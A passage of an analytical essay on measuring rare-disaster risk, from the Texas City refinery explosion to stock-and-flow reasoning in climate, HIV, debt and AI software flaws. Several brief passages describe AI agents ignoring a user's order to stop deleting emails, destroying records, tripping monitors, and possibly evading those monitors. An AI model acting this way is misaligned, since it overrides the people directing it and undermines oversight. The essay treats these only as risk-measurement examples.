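Yet similar minor failures had been common before the explosion. The stack had released flammable material eight times, and BP or the previous owner had investigated only two of those releases as safety incidents. The liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years. The CSB describes the errors on the day of the explosion as more serious than those in past startups but similar in kind.

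Texas City is therefore evidence for both sides of the dispute. Injuries from falls did not predict the explosion, but overfilling the same tower was an early stage of the same accident. Minor failures are informative when a disaster would have to pass through them, or when both result from the same neglected equipment. Investigators who know how an accident happened can recognise its early stages more easily than managers could beforehand. But a refinery business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that someone would probably be killed at the site in the next 12 to 18 months.

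### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety engineers call injuries and leaks lagging indicators, because they record failures that have already happened. Leading indicators measure whether precautions are in place, such as whether inspectors have checked the relief valves on time. The Baker Panel recommended using both. Major accidents are rare and often have unrelated causes, so past accidents are a poor guide to future ones.

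Leading indicators can also mislead. In the panel's data, overdue inspections at Texas City fell 78% in the years before the explosion, from 8,050 in 2000 to 1,788 in 2004. Some kinds of equipment are missing from the earlier figures, so the true improvement is unclear. The total also obscured a rise in storage tanks overdue for inspection, from 9 in 2003 to 342 in 2004, while overdue relief valves fell from 565 to 263.

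Another BP refinery, Cherry Point, reported no overdue inspections for 2002, although a BP audit that year found 207 valves, tanks and vessels overdue for inspection. The audit and the report may refer to different dates, but the panel's consultants later found overdue inspections there too, and the panel questioned whether the refinery's data were valid.

The CSB called on BP's senior executives to improve incident reporting and adopt new safety indicators. It also made recommendations to the industry, and in 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard that sorts process-safety indicators into four tiers. The right-hand column of the table lists what similar tiers might contain for an AI agent with access to a company's files.

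| Tier | At a refinery | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A leak with serious consequences, such as a death or a large fire | The agent destroys records that nobody can recover |
| 2 | A leak with lesser consequences | The agent deletes files that staff restore from a backup |
| 3 | A demand on a safety system, such as a relief valve opening | A monitor blocks the agent from deleting files |
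| 4 | Lapses in routine precautions, such as overdue inspections | Staff leave the monitor's alerts unread for a week |

Events in the lower tiers are more common, so they give a company more data and earlier warning, but outsiders see them least. Oil companies publish their Tier 1 and 2 events and use the other two tiers mainly for internal management. Public archives of AI incidents similarly consist mostly of alleged harms, while blocked actions and unread alerts stay in companies' logs.

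The tiers are useful only for disasters that have a smaller version. An agent that keeps deleting emails after its user tells it to stop, as one reportedly did at Meta, could do much more damage if it ignored commands while running a power grid. Counting such cases is therefore a reasonable way to track the risk of losing control of an agent. Counting deepfake scams doesn't help track that risk. For a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help, there may be no public minor incidents to count, because an attacker who fails has good reason to hide the attempt.

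### What a clean record can rule out

When there are no relevant minor failures to count, people often point to the absence of disasters. This is evidence too, and the 3/n limit that applies to failed capability tests shows how much. If a disaster has probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance only 5%:

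(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. The approximation is good once n is more than about 30.

The CSB compiled data on 19 startups of the Texas City tower. Nineteen startups without an explosion would be compatible with a chance of explosion as high as 15% each time. After a million agent runs without a disaster, the chance of one could still be as high as three in a million per run. At that rate, a company that ran its agents a million times a day could expect about 1,100 disasters a year.

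Suppose a billion people use a chatbot for a year and none of them causes a catastrophe with it. The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is then three catastrophes per billion users per year. If the rate were that high and another billion people used the chatbot the next year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 95%. In general, n trials without a disaster cannot rule out, at this level of confidence, a 95% chance of at least one in the next n.

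The true rate may be far below the upper bound. Someone who treated every value of p as equally likely at the start would, after a clean year, expect about a 50% chance that the next year would also be clean. Most people have better reasons to think a catastrophe unlikely, but those reasons do not come from the clean record.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that nothing changes between them. AI breaks both assumptions:

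- **Independence.** Many runs of one model are near-copies of each other. If a million runs consist of 1,000 tasks repeated 1,000 times, and the task alone determines whether the model fails, there are really only 1,000 trials. The bound rises from three per million to three per thousand.
- **No change.** Developers replace their models every few months. If a company changed its model after the first 900,000 runs, only 100,000 apply to the current one, and the bound is 30 per million. Users change as well. Attackers learn which requests work and then repeat them, so next year's requests will not be a random sample of the same kind as this year's.

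It also assumes that someone would have noticed a disaster. That is reasonable for an explosion, but less so for a hidden flaw that an agent has written into widely used software. The Baker Panel warned that time without an accident can make people complacent. Financial markets, too, are often calm before a crisis.

### Average scores and worst behaviour

A test score is usually an average, which hides occasional failures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) examined whether models that can solve problems most people find easy do so every time. They tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

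The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%, and the best scored 92.4%. All five solved every group of questions at least once, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than lack of ability.

Much of that drop follows from simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time will get all four of four independent tries right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The drop is larger for agents, which may need to take 100 correct steps to finish a task. At 97% per step, an agent would complete about 5% of tasks without an error, and even at 99.9% it would make at least one error in about one task in ten.

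The exam overstates how often models fail at ordinary simple tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misreading the colours on a neon sign does not make a model more likely to help with a cyberattack, just as a worker tripping on a step does not make a refinery more likely to explode. The exam does show that a model can score 97% and still fail in ways that users would find absurd.

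The cost of the worst failures can matter more to risk than how often failures occur. Suppose agent A makes a $100 mistake in 1% of its tasks. Agent B does so in only 0.1%, but once in a million tasks it also sends $10 million to the wrong account. Agent A costs its owner an average of $1 per task, and agent B costs $10.10. On a test of 1,000 tasks, agent B would look ten times as reliable, and the test would have a 0.1% chance of including the large error. Even a test of a million tasks would miss it 37% of the time. If a test did include the error, most safety benchmarks still would not record the difference in cost, because they count every failure equally.

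### Estimating a disaster from its parts

Aviation has the same problem. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the US aviation regulator's limit for catastrophic failures of less than one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this through a record free of such failures would take three billion hours, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead estimate the chance of each step that could lead to a crash and combine the results.

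They use two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For the tower at Texas City, an event tree might contain four steps, of which only the first has a figure from the refinery's history:

| Step | Chance, given the previous steps |
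|---|---|
| Liquid rises above the range of the gauge | 75% |
| Alarm and operators both miss it | 4% (invented) |
| Liquid escapes from the stack | 50% (invented) |
| The vapour ignites | 20% (invented) |
| Explosion in a given startup | 0.3% |

Nineteen startups without an explosion could not have distinguished this risk from zero, because a 0.3% risk per startup would produce no explosion in 19 startups about 94% of the time. The tree can distinguish it from zero because it uses the near misses. This version of Heinrich's idea is sound because it separately estimates how often each kind of minor failure becomes a major one.

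Multiplying the four estimates also multiplies their errors. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about nine. If all four are wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 81.

The tree also gives the wrong probability if it assumes that steps fail independently when they share a cause. Suppose a gauge and an alarm each fail in 1% of startups. Both will fail in one startup in 10,000 if the failures are independent, but in up to one in 100 if the same poor maintenance causes them. At Texas City, the gauge, the alarm and a glass panel for checking the level by eye all failed, and managers already knew that the gauge and the panel were faulty. AI safeguards can share weaknesses too. If an agent fails to recognize a disguised request, a monitor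 built from the same model may also miss it.

Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, want AI developers to use this approach. A developer would first state a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. In their example, the developer accepts at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It would take 29 years without such an incident to confirm that the risk is within even this undemanding limit.

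The developer would therefore translate the tolerance into two measurable quantities. A key risk indicator is a sign of danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attacks they block. Once the risk indicator crosses a threshold, the control indicator must reach a corresponding threshold, or development stops.

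Suppose the highest acceptable chance of a certain attack is 1% a year, and experts think a model with a given hacking score would raise that chance to 20% if it had no safeguards. The safeguards then need to prevent at least 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed (20% × 0.05 = 1%). If the next model would raise the chance to 50%, they need to prevent at least 98%. If a test showed that the safeguards stop 96%, the first model would be within the limit, but the second would exceed it, which would be a reason to halt work on it.

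The difficult part is getting from a hacking score to the 20%. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would become the benchmark, so a pass would correspond to an estimated increase in risk. This is clearly better than choosing tasks first and guessing at their significance later. But the link would still rest on the experts' judgement, which few of them could check against actual attacks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that AI is changing too quickly for a stable scientific consensus to form.

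### What 272 experts think

Researchers can also ask experts directly how likely a disaster is. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 specialists that used the Delphi method, in which participants typically give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The specialists considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons. Assuming companies and governments took no new precautions, their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the risks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

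The "catastrophe" in these alarming numbers could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion in damage. Someone thinking of an AI-related financial loss on that scale and someone thinking of a pandemic could both answer 10%.

Averages can also hide disagreement. If four-fifths of a panel say 1% and the rest say 50%, the average is 10.8%, an estimate nobody gave. Readers can't combine the 18 risks into one total without knowing how they overlap. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if the same event would count under all 18 headings. The risks are not independent, because competition between companies, one item on the list, could easily lead to dangerous capabilities, another item.

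The estimates rest on the judgement of people who mostly work on AI risk. They know more about it than most people, but they may have chosen that work because they think the risk is high. Nobody can yet compare their answers with a record of past catastrophes, and waiting until 2030 will not help much. Suppose one expert gives a particular catastrophe a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and another gives it 1%. Five years without that catastrophe would favour the second expert by odds of only 1.1 to 1, because the first had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%.

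Evidence about the earlier steps could show much sooner which of the two experts is closer to right. If they disagree because one thinks agents will often try to evade their monitors and the other thinks they almost never will, a company with logs of millions of agent runs could settle that point within weeks.

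## How climate science, epidemiology and finance separate stocks from flows

BP fell behind on fixing known safety problems at Texas City while its injury rate improved. Injuries per year are a flow, and the backlog of unfixed problems is a stock. Climate scientists, epidemiologists and economists have used this distinction for decades.

### The accumulation equation

All stocks obey the same equation:

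stock tomorrow = stock today + inflow − outflow

"Tomorrow" can mean next month or next year, as long as the inflow and outflow cover the same period. A stock can keep rising while its inflow falls. Suppose a hospital treats 120 people a month from its waiting list, and the number joining the list falls by 20 each month. The list still grows in any month when more than 120 people join.

| Month | Waiting at the start | Join the list | Treated | Waiting at the end |
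|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 1,080 |
| 2 | 1,080 | 180 | 120 | 1,140 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 160 | 120 | 1,180 |
| 4 | 1,180 | 140 | 120 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 120 | 120 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 100 | 120 | 1,180 |

The number of people joining halves, yet the list ends up 18% longer than it began. It stops growing only when the inflow falls to match the outflow of 120 a month. If 100 people a month join after that, the hospital will need another nine months to cut the list back to 1,000.

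### Why people misread accumulation

The arithmetic of stocks and flows is easy, but educated people often get it wrong. In 2000, Linda Booth Sweeney and John Sterman showed graduate students at an elite university a picture of a bathtub and graphs of the water flowing in and out, then asked them to sketch the amount of water in the tub over time. Fewer than half were correct. *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008) tested several possible explanations.

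In the basic task, 173 graduate students at MIT, all of whom had studied calculus, looked at a graph of the number of people entering and leaving a department store each minute for half an hour. Nearly all of them could read the graph, with 96% identifying the minute when the most people entered and 95% the minute when the most left. But only 44% could tell when the most people were in the store, and 31% when the fewest were. The most common mistake was to say that the store was fullest when arrivals most exceeded departures. It was fullest five minutes later, when departures caught up with arrivals.

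A later class received an easier version with 12 minutes of data. Here are the numbers, with the answer added in the last row.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering | 9 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Leaving | 8 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| Change since the start | 1 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 1 | −3 | −8 | −12 |

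The store is fullest around minute 7 and emptiest at the end. Only 56% of the students got the first answer right and 46% the second. Giving them a table or a written description instead of a graph did not help.

Motivating people did not improve their answers either. Cronin and colleagues told 32 undergraduates that they could leave as soon as they had answered every question correctly, but would otherwise have to stay for an hour. On the first try, 16% correctly identified when the store was fullest, about the same share as in a group without this incentive. Some still had the wrong answer when the hour ended.

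In the simplest task, 37 undergraduates had to write down how many people were in a store after each of the first five minutes. The store started empty, and every minute ten people entered and five left. The correct answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Nearly half the students got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5.

Cronin and colleagues attribute many of the errors to a "correlation heuristic", the assumption that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows. To test this, they asked 282 MIT students to draw the number of people in the store over time. Of the 46% who drew it wrongly, 71% copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow (inflow minus outflow). They write in the introduction that a large majority make this assumption, but their figures imply that only about a third of the students did.

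Some of the other experiments were too small to be conclusive. One compared the store with a bathtub and with two moving cars, but it had 13 to 18 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from a more familiar setting. The basic result doesn't depend on those comparisons, though, because it appeared in several classes at three universities.

People probably keep using the heuristic because it often works. If a net inflow grows exponentially, so does the stock. Cronin and colleagues note that the US federal deficit and the national debt had a 0.80 correlation from 1950 to 2005. People who have watched a flow and its stock rise together for decades have little reason to notice that the flow adds to the stock until the flow starts to fall.

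### Carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide emissions are a flow, measured in tonnes per year. The carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is a stock, which scientists usually express as a concentration in parts per million. The main outflow is absorption by plants, soils and oceans.

Fossil fuel emissions fell sharply in 2020 because of the pandemic. Researchers first estimated the fall at about 7%, and *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, now puts it at 5.7%. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere still rose by 2.6 ppm that year, to a global average of 412.5 ppm, according to *Carbon dioxide levels are now higher than at anytime in the past*, an announcement by NOAA, the US agency that monitors the oceans and atmosphere. It was the fifth-largest annual rise in 63 years of records.

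The fall in emissions slowed the rise in carbon dioxide concentration only slightly. Emissions fell by about 2 billion tonnes, and it takes about 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to raise the concentration by 1 ppm, so the fall could have reduced the year's increase by at most about 0.3 ppm. This fits the estimate of Pieter Tans, a NOAA scientist, that the increase would have been the largest on record without the fall in emissions.

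An effect of 0.3 ppm is hard to detect because the outflow also varies. The Keeling Curve, a long-running record from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, rose by 2.0 ppm in 2020. That was about a fifth less than in 2019 but the same as in 2014, when there was no pandemic. The global rise slowed from 3.6 ppm between 2023 and 2024 to 2.8 ppm the following year, according to CBS News' *Greenhouse gas levels set records in 2025, U.N. says, expressing alarm*. A scientist at the World Meteorological Organization attributed the slowdown to fewer fires and to the recovery of plants and soils after El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that weakens their uptake of carbon. Someone who looked only at the concentration might have attributed it to climate policy instead.

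Counting every inflow is also important, because one can fall while the total rises. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil fuel emissions will fall by 0.4%, to 38.2 billion tonnes. But emissions from deforestation and other land-use changes are likely to rise, taking the total inflow from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. Even the fall in fossil emissions is uncertain, since CSIRO gives a range from a 1.5% decrease to a 0.6% increase.

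Land and oceans have absorbed 49% of human carbon dioxide emissions over the past decade. To stop the concentration in the air from rising, countries would therefore have to cut emissions by about half immediately. Emissions would then have to keep falling, because land and oceans absorb less as they come into balance with the air.

Climate scientists have turned this into a measure that governments can use, the remaining carbon budget. It is the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming reaches a given level. CSIRO estimates that 150 billion tonnes remain for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, or about three and a half years of emissions at the current rate. If total emissions fell by 5.7% every year from 2027, a drop the size of the pandemic's, that budget would last about four years. Emissions would eventually add up to about 720 billion tonnes, more than the 510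 billion left for 1.7°C but less than the 1,035 billion left for 2°C. Governments cannot tell from an annual emissions figure which of these limits they are on course to break.

### HIV and the effect of better treatment

Epidemiologists distinguish incidence, the rate at which people develop a disease (a flow), from prevalence, the share of people who have it at a given time (a stock). People leave the stock when they recover or die, so if a disease lasts longer, a smaller share of patients leaves the stock in a given period.

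Suppose a fraction P of a population of N people has a disease that lasts D years on average, and healthy people catch it at a rate of i per year. Each year i(1 − P)N people join the stock and PN/D leave it. In a steady state these are equal, which gives

P / (1 − P) = i × D

When the disease is rare, 1 − P is close to 1, so prevalence is about incidence × duration. If 0.1% of healthy people catch a disease each year and it lasts ten years, about 1% of the population will have it. The approximation overstates the prevalence of common diseases. If incidence × duration is 0.43, the true prevalence is 30%, not 43%.

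The formula explains why better medical care can increase prevalence. In a hypothetical region of a million people, 1,000 catch HIV each year and live with it for an average of 10 years. A new treatment then raises that average to 40 years and halves new infections by making patients less infectious.

| | Before treatment | First year of treatment | New steady state |
|---|---|---|---|
| New infections per year | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
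| Average years living with HIV | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| People with HIV at the start of the year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Deaths per year among people with HIV | 1,000 | 250 | 500 |

Prevalence eventually doubles because fewer people die. If the yearly chance of death is constant, the number of people with HIV will have reached only about 12,200 after ten years. Deaths also rise again, from 250 to 500 a year, but only because more people have HIV, and many of them will die in old age of something else. A health minister who treated either rise as a failure might end the programme.

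The worldwide pattern is similar. UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, estimates that new infections fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2024 and that deaths from AIDS fell by more than half. Over the same period, the number of people living with HIV grew from a little over 30 million to about 41 million.

A better stock to watch is the number of people with HIV who are not receiving treatment, because they are the most likely to fall ill and to infect others. Between 2010 and 2024, the number of people on treatment rose from fewer than 8 million to more than 31 million, so the number untreated fell from over 20 million to about 9 million, even though the total number of people with HIV rose. This fall cannot be seen in either the total or the number of new infections. To judge whether a growing stock is bad news, one has to know why it grew and what it consists of.

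### Debt and calm markets

A government's deficit is the amount by which it spends more than it collects in a year, and its debt is the total it owes. As Cronin and colleagues point out, the debt falls only if the government runs a surplus. Between the 2011 and 2015 fiscal years, the US federal deficit fell from about $1.3 trillion to about $0.4 trillion, while the debt held by the public rose from about $10 trillion to about $13 trillion. Politicians could truthfully say that they had cut the deficit by two-thirds, and a voter could have wrongly concluded from this that the debt was shrinking.

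Private debt poses a harder problem, because the usual measures of risk can encourage people to borrow more. Banks and investors often judge risk by volatility, or how much prices have moved recently. A bank with $10 million of its own money might borrow to buy assets until a bad month, which it defines as a price fall of 2.5 standard deviations, would cost it all $10 million.

| | Volatile market | Calm market |
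|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of monthly price changes | 4% | 2% |
| Assets the bank buys | $100 million | $200 million |
| Expected loss in a bad month | $10 million | $10 million |
| Own money left after prices fall 3% | $7 million | $4 million |
| Assets it must sell to restore its former ratio | $27 million | $114 million |

By the bank's own measure, the risk is the same in both markets. But in the calm market the bank holds 20 dollars of assets for each dollar of its own money, twice as much as in the other market, and a 6% fall in prices would bankrupt it. Even a 3% fall would force it to sell more than half of its assets to get back to that ratio. If many banks do this at once, the sales push prices down further and force more sales.

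Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov called a related result the "volatility paradox" in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (2014). In their model, skilled investors borrow to buy productive assets. When the shocks to those assets become smaller, the investors borrow more and keep a thinner cushion against losses. After enough losses, they have to sell to people who would use the assets less productively, so prices drop sharply. Crises in the model therefore still bring large price swings even when the original shocks are very small.

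Strictly, this result compares economies with larger and smaller shocks. Economists also use the term more loosely for a single economy in which a long calm encourages borrowing, so that vulnerability builds up while measured risk is low. Historical data also support this version. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, in *Learning from History* (2018), studied 60 countries over periods of up to two centuries and found that prolonged low volatility helped to predict banking crises, whereas the level of volatility did not. Calm is therefore a poor reason for confidence, though most calm periods do not end in a crisis.

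Regulators responded by tracking the stock of debt directly. The credit-to-GDP gap is the debt of households and non-financial companies as a share of a country's annual output, or gross domestic product (GDP), minus the long-run trend of that share. Statisticians calculate the trend using only the data available at the time. If private debt is 160% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 10 percentage points.

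In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, made the gap a guide for an extra capital requirement. No extra capital is due for a gap below 2 points, and the full 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets is due for a gap of 10 or more. In between, the formula is

extra capital = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

so a gap of 6 points implies 1.25%. National regulators use the result as a starting point and do not have to follow it.

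The gap has given false alarms. Around early 2016, it reached about 30 points in China and was above 10 in Canada, but neither country had a banking crisis in the next three years, a common period for judging such warnings. A warning needs a deadline to be useful as a forecast, because without one it can never be wrong. China's severe property slump from 2021 therefore doesn't count as a success for the gap, although one could argue that the warning was merely early.

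False alarms are common partly because crises are rare. Suppose a crisis follows within three years in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the gap gives a warning in 70 of those 100 and in 135 of the other 900. Two-thirds of the warnings are then false, even though the gap gave a warning before most of the crises and gave no warning in 85% of the other cases. Because banking crises are so expensive, this record may still justify a modest precaution such as extra capital, but it would not justify closing the banks.

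Some false alarms come from a fall in GDP, the ratio's denominator. If private debt stays the same and GDP falls by 5%, a debt-to-GDP ratio of 150% rises to 158%, and the gap widens by nearly 8 points. Under the formula, banks should then hold more capital in a recession, when regulators usually want them to keep lending.

### What a reliable stock measure needs

Carbon dioxide, HIV infections and government debt have defined units. A tonne of carbon dioxide adds the same amount to the atmosphere whether it comes from a car or a forest fire, so it makes sense to add up tonnes. HIV cases differ more from one another, so the number of people without treatment is often more useful than the total. A dollar of government debt is easy to count, but debt due next week is more dangerous than debt due in 30 years.

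Researchers also know the main inflows and outflows, so they can explain changes in the stock. For example, they found that atmospheric carbon dioxide grew more slowly after 2024 largely because the land absorbed more of it. Without separate figures for new infections and deaths, nobody could tell whether HIV prevalence rose because prevention failed or because treatment kept more people alive.

Most importantly, someone measures the stock without relying on the flows. The accumulation equation can give the current stock from a known starting stock and the flows since then, but it also adds up any errors in those flows. If the invented hospital records five extra people as treated every month, its calculated waiting list will be 300 people too short after five years. Random errors accumulate more slowly. If each month's error averages zero with a standard deviation of ten people, the standard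 deviation after 60 months is about 77 (10 × √60). Counting the people on the list removes both kinds of error.

NOAA uses air samples to measure how much carbon dioxide is in the atmosphere. If a country hid some of the coal it burned, its official emissions would be too low, but the carbon dioxide would still reach the atmosphere and the samples. To estimate how many people have HIV, epidemiologists offer blood tests to people in randomly chosen households. Clinics' records alone would mislead them, because doubling the number of tests could increase diagnoses even if no more people were infected.

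Analysts can check reported US deficits against the Treasury's record of what it owes. The four deficits from 2012 to 2015 add up to about $2.7 trillion, but the debt grew by about $3 trillion, so adding up the deficits leaves out about a tenth of the new debt. Much of the difference comes from borrowing to fund such things as student loans, which the deficit does not count in full.

Financial vulnerability has no comparable measure. It depends on how much people owe, how soon they must repay, who would have to sell in a panic and who would buy, and economists have no agreed unit that combines these. They can measure private debt accurately but cannot check their estimates of vulnerability until a crisis comes.

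## Whether AI risk builds up like a stock

Risk is the chance and severity of harm over a period. It does not carry over from one period to the next, so risk itself is not a stock. A company with a 1% chance of a serious data breach each year has about a 10% chance of at least one in ten years. But if it gets through nine years without a breach and nothing else has changed, its chance in the tenth year is still 1%.

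The things that determine the chance can build up, though. If the company leaves more flaws unrepaired in its software each year, its chance of a breach will probably rise each year too. In the simplest case,

expected harm per year = items in the stock × chance that an item causes harm in a year × average damage

Carbon dioxide works well as a stock because it has a unit, scientists know its main inflows and outflows, and they can measure the total without relying on those flows. In AI, the most likely candidates for a stock are copies of released models, unfixed software flaws, and people's reliance on AI systems together with the permissions they give those systems.

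### Copies that nobody can recall

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can keep a copy that the developer cannot delete. The same is true of other published software. The creator of Roop, a free program for swapping faces in videos, stopped supporting it after another developer put a problematic video in its documentation. According to the closing notice, preserved in GitHub's *Roop*, users can still run the program.

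Abraham and colleagues tried to measure a stock of this kind for deepfakes. They took 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering March 2017 to September 2025, and estimated an "installed base" of deepfake tools. Their raw material was stars, the bookmarks that users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like, for eight programs that fake faces or voices. Each star had a half-life of 24 months, so it counted in full when new, as a half after two years and as a quarter after four:

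installed base this month = 0.97 × installed base last month + new stars

This is the accumulation equation with an outflow of about 3% a month. If the programs gained 1,000 stars every month, the base would level off at about 35,000, or at about 9,000 if the half-life were six months.

Abraham and colleagues then used a statistical model to predict each month's incidents from the installed base, Google searches for "deepfake" and a time trend. They treated the gap between actual and predicted incidents as a measure of risk and searched for dates when its average level shifted. They found the main shift in March 2022 and report that risk stayed elevated for the next 43 months, until the data ended. They call the change irreversible and suggest this is because no one can recall the tools, whereas a regulator can order a company to take its self-driving cars off the road.

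The study links the break to the release of Roop and a similar program, FaceFusion, but neither was on GitHub in March 2022. Roop's page there dates from 28 May 2023 and FaceFusion's from 17 August 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. The study's own appendix credits Roop with a "viral explosion" in 2023.

The date of the break is also unstable. It moves to February 2022 with a half-life of six or 12 months. When Abraham and colleagues reran the analysis with 24 months, the value in their main analysis, it moved to September 2021. Dividing the data more finely puts the biggest jump in January 2023, when incidents rose from an average of 0.7 a month to 6.7. That date is more plausible, but still over four months too early for Roop to have caused the jump.

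The claim that risk was elevated over the 43 months rests on their average, and risk was not elevated in every month. When the study divides the months into shorter periods, the last eight months fall below its threshold for elevated risk, even though they had the highest rate of incidents, at 13.2 a month. A separate method of grouping the months put only 30 of the 43 in the high-risk group.

A larger problem is that the measure of risk cannot test whether the stock of tools matters. Measured risk is the actual number of incidents minus the number predicted by a model in which incidents rise in proportion to that stock. If twice as many tools caused twice as many incidents, the prediction would rise by the same amount and measured risk would not change. Deepfake incidents have clearly become more common in the database, but the study does not show that this is because old tools have accumulated.

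Stars are also an imperfect measure of the stock, because someone can star a program and never run it, or download it without starring it. The half-life is an assumption about how quickly people abandon old tools, and the study has no separate count of how many people still use them. Ecosyste.ms lists 6,742 forks of Roop (copies made by other GitHub users), but this excludes copies on people's own computers.

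### Hidden flaws and known flaws

Software flaws are easier to count. Publicly known ones are listed in an international catalogue called CVE. By mid-November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new entries for the year, over twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, 2026). Another tracker had counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025 (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

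The increase has been hard to predict. As late as June, FIRST, an international association of security teams, expected about 66,000 entries for the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Some of the growth came from organisations adding old flaws that were missing from the catalogue.

The yearly number of entries is a flow. It moves flaws from a hidden stock, which nobody has found, to a known one:

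hidden flaws tomorrow = hidden flaws today + newly written flaws − discoveries

known unfixed flaws tomorrow = known unfixed flaws today + discoveries − fixes

Adding the two equations cancels out the discoveries, so finding flaws does not change the total number of unfixed flaws. That total falls only when fixes outnumber newly written flaws.

Suppose a program starts the month with 1,000 hidden flaws and 20 known ones, and its programmers accidentally write 30 more.

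| | Ordinary search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws discovered | 50 | 200 |
| Flaws fixed | 40 | 60 |
| Hidden at the end of the month | 980 | 830 |
| Known but unfixed at the end | 30 | 160 |
| Total unfixed | 1,010 | 990 |

AI search leaves the program with slightly fewer flaws but more than five times as many known ones. Whether the program is safer depends largely on who knows about those flaws. If only its maintainers do, they know what to repair, but if attackers also know, the 160 known flaws may be more dangerous than all the hidden ones.

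A company that finds flaws in its own product can avoid a large backlog. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Google fixed 433 flaws in one Chrome update in July 2026, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, and that it found 401 of the 433 itself. The higher count is therefore a sign of improving security rather than worsening security.

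Open-source projects, many of which depend on a few volunteers, have more trouble keeping up. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source programs itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. By early November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Two months earlier, the figures were 202 and 2,096, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Over those two months, the known backlog more than doubled, while recorded fixes rose by 15.

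The true backlog is probably smaller than the ledger suggests. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) presents these numbers as a failure. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's review against Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws with a published fix, including cases where the maintainers never answered Anthropic's report. By that count, about 12% of the flaws Anthropic has reported to maintainers would have a published fix, rather than 4%. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities.

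Some reports do not describe real flaws either. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports by early November. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had not yet assessed the other nine.

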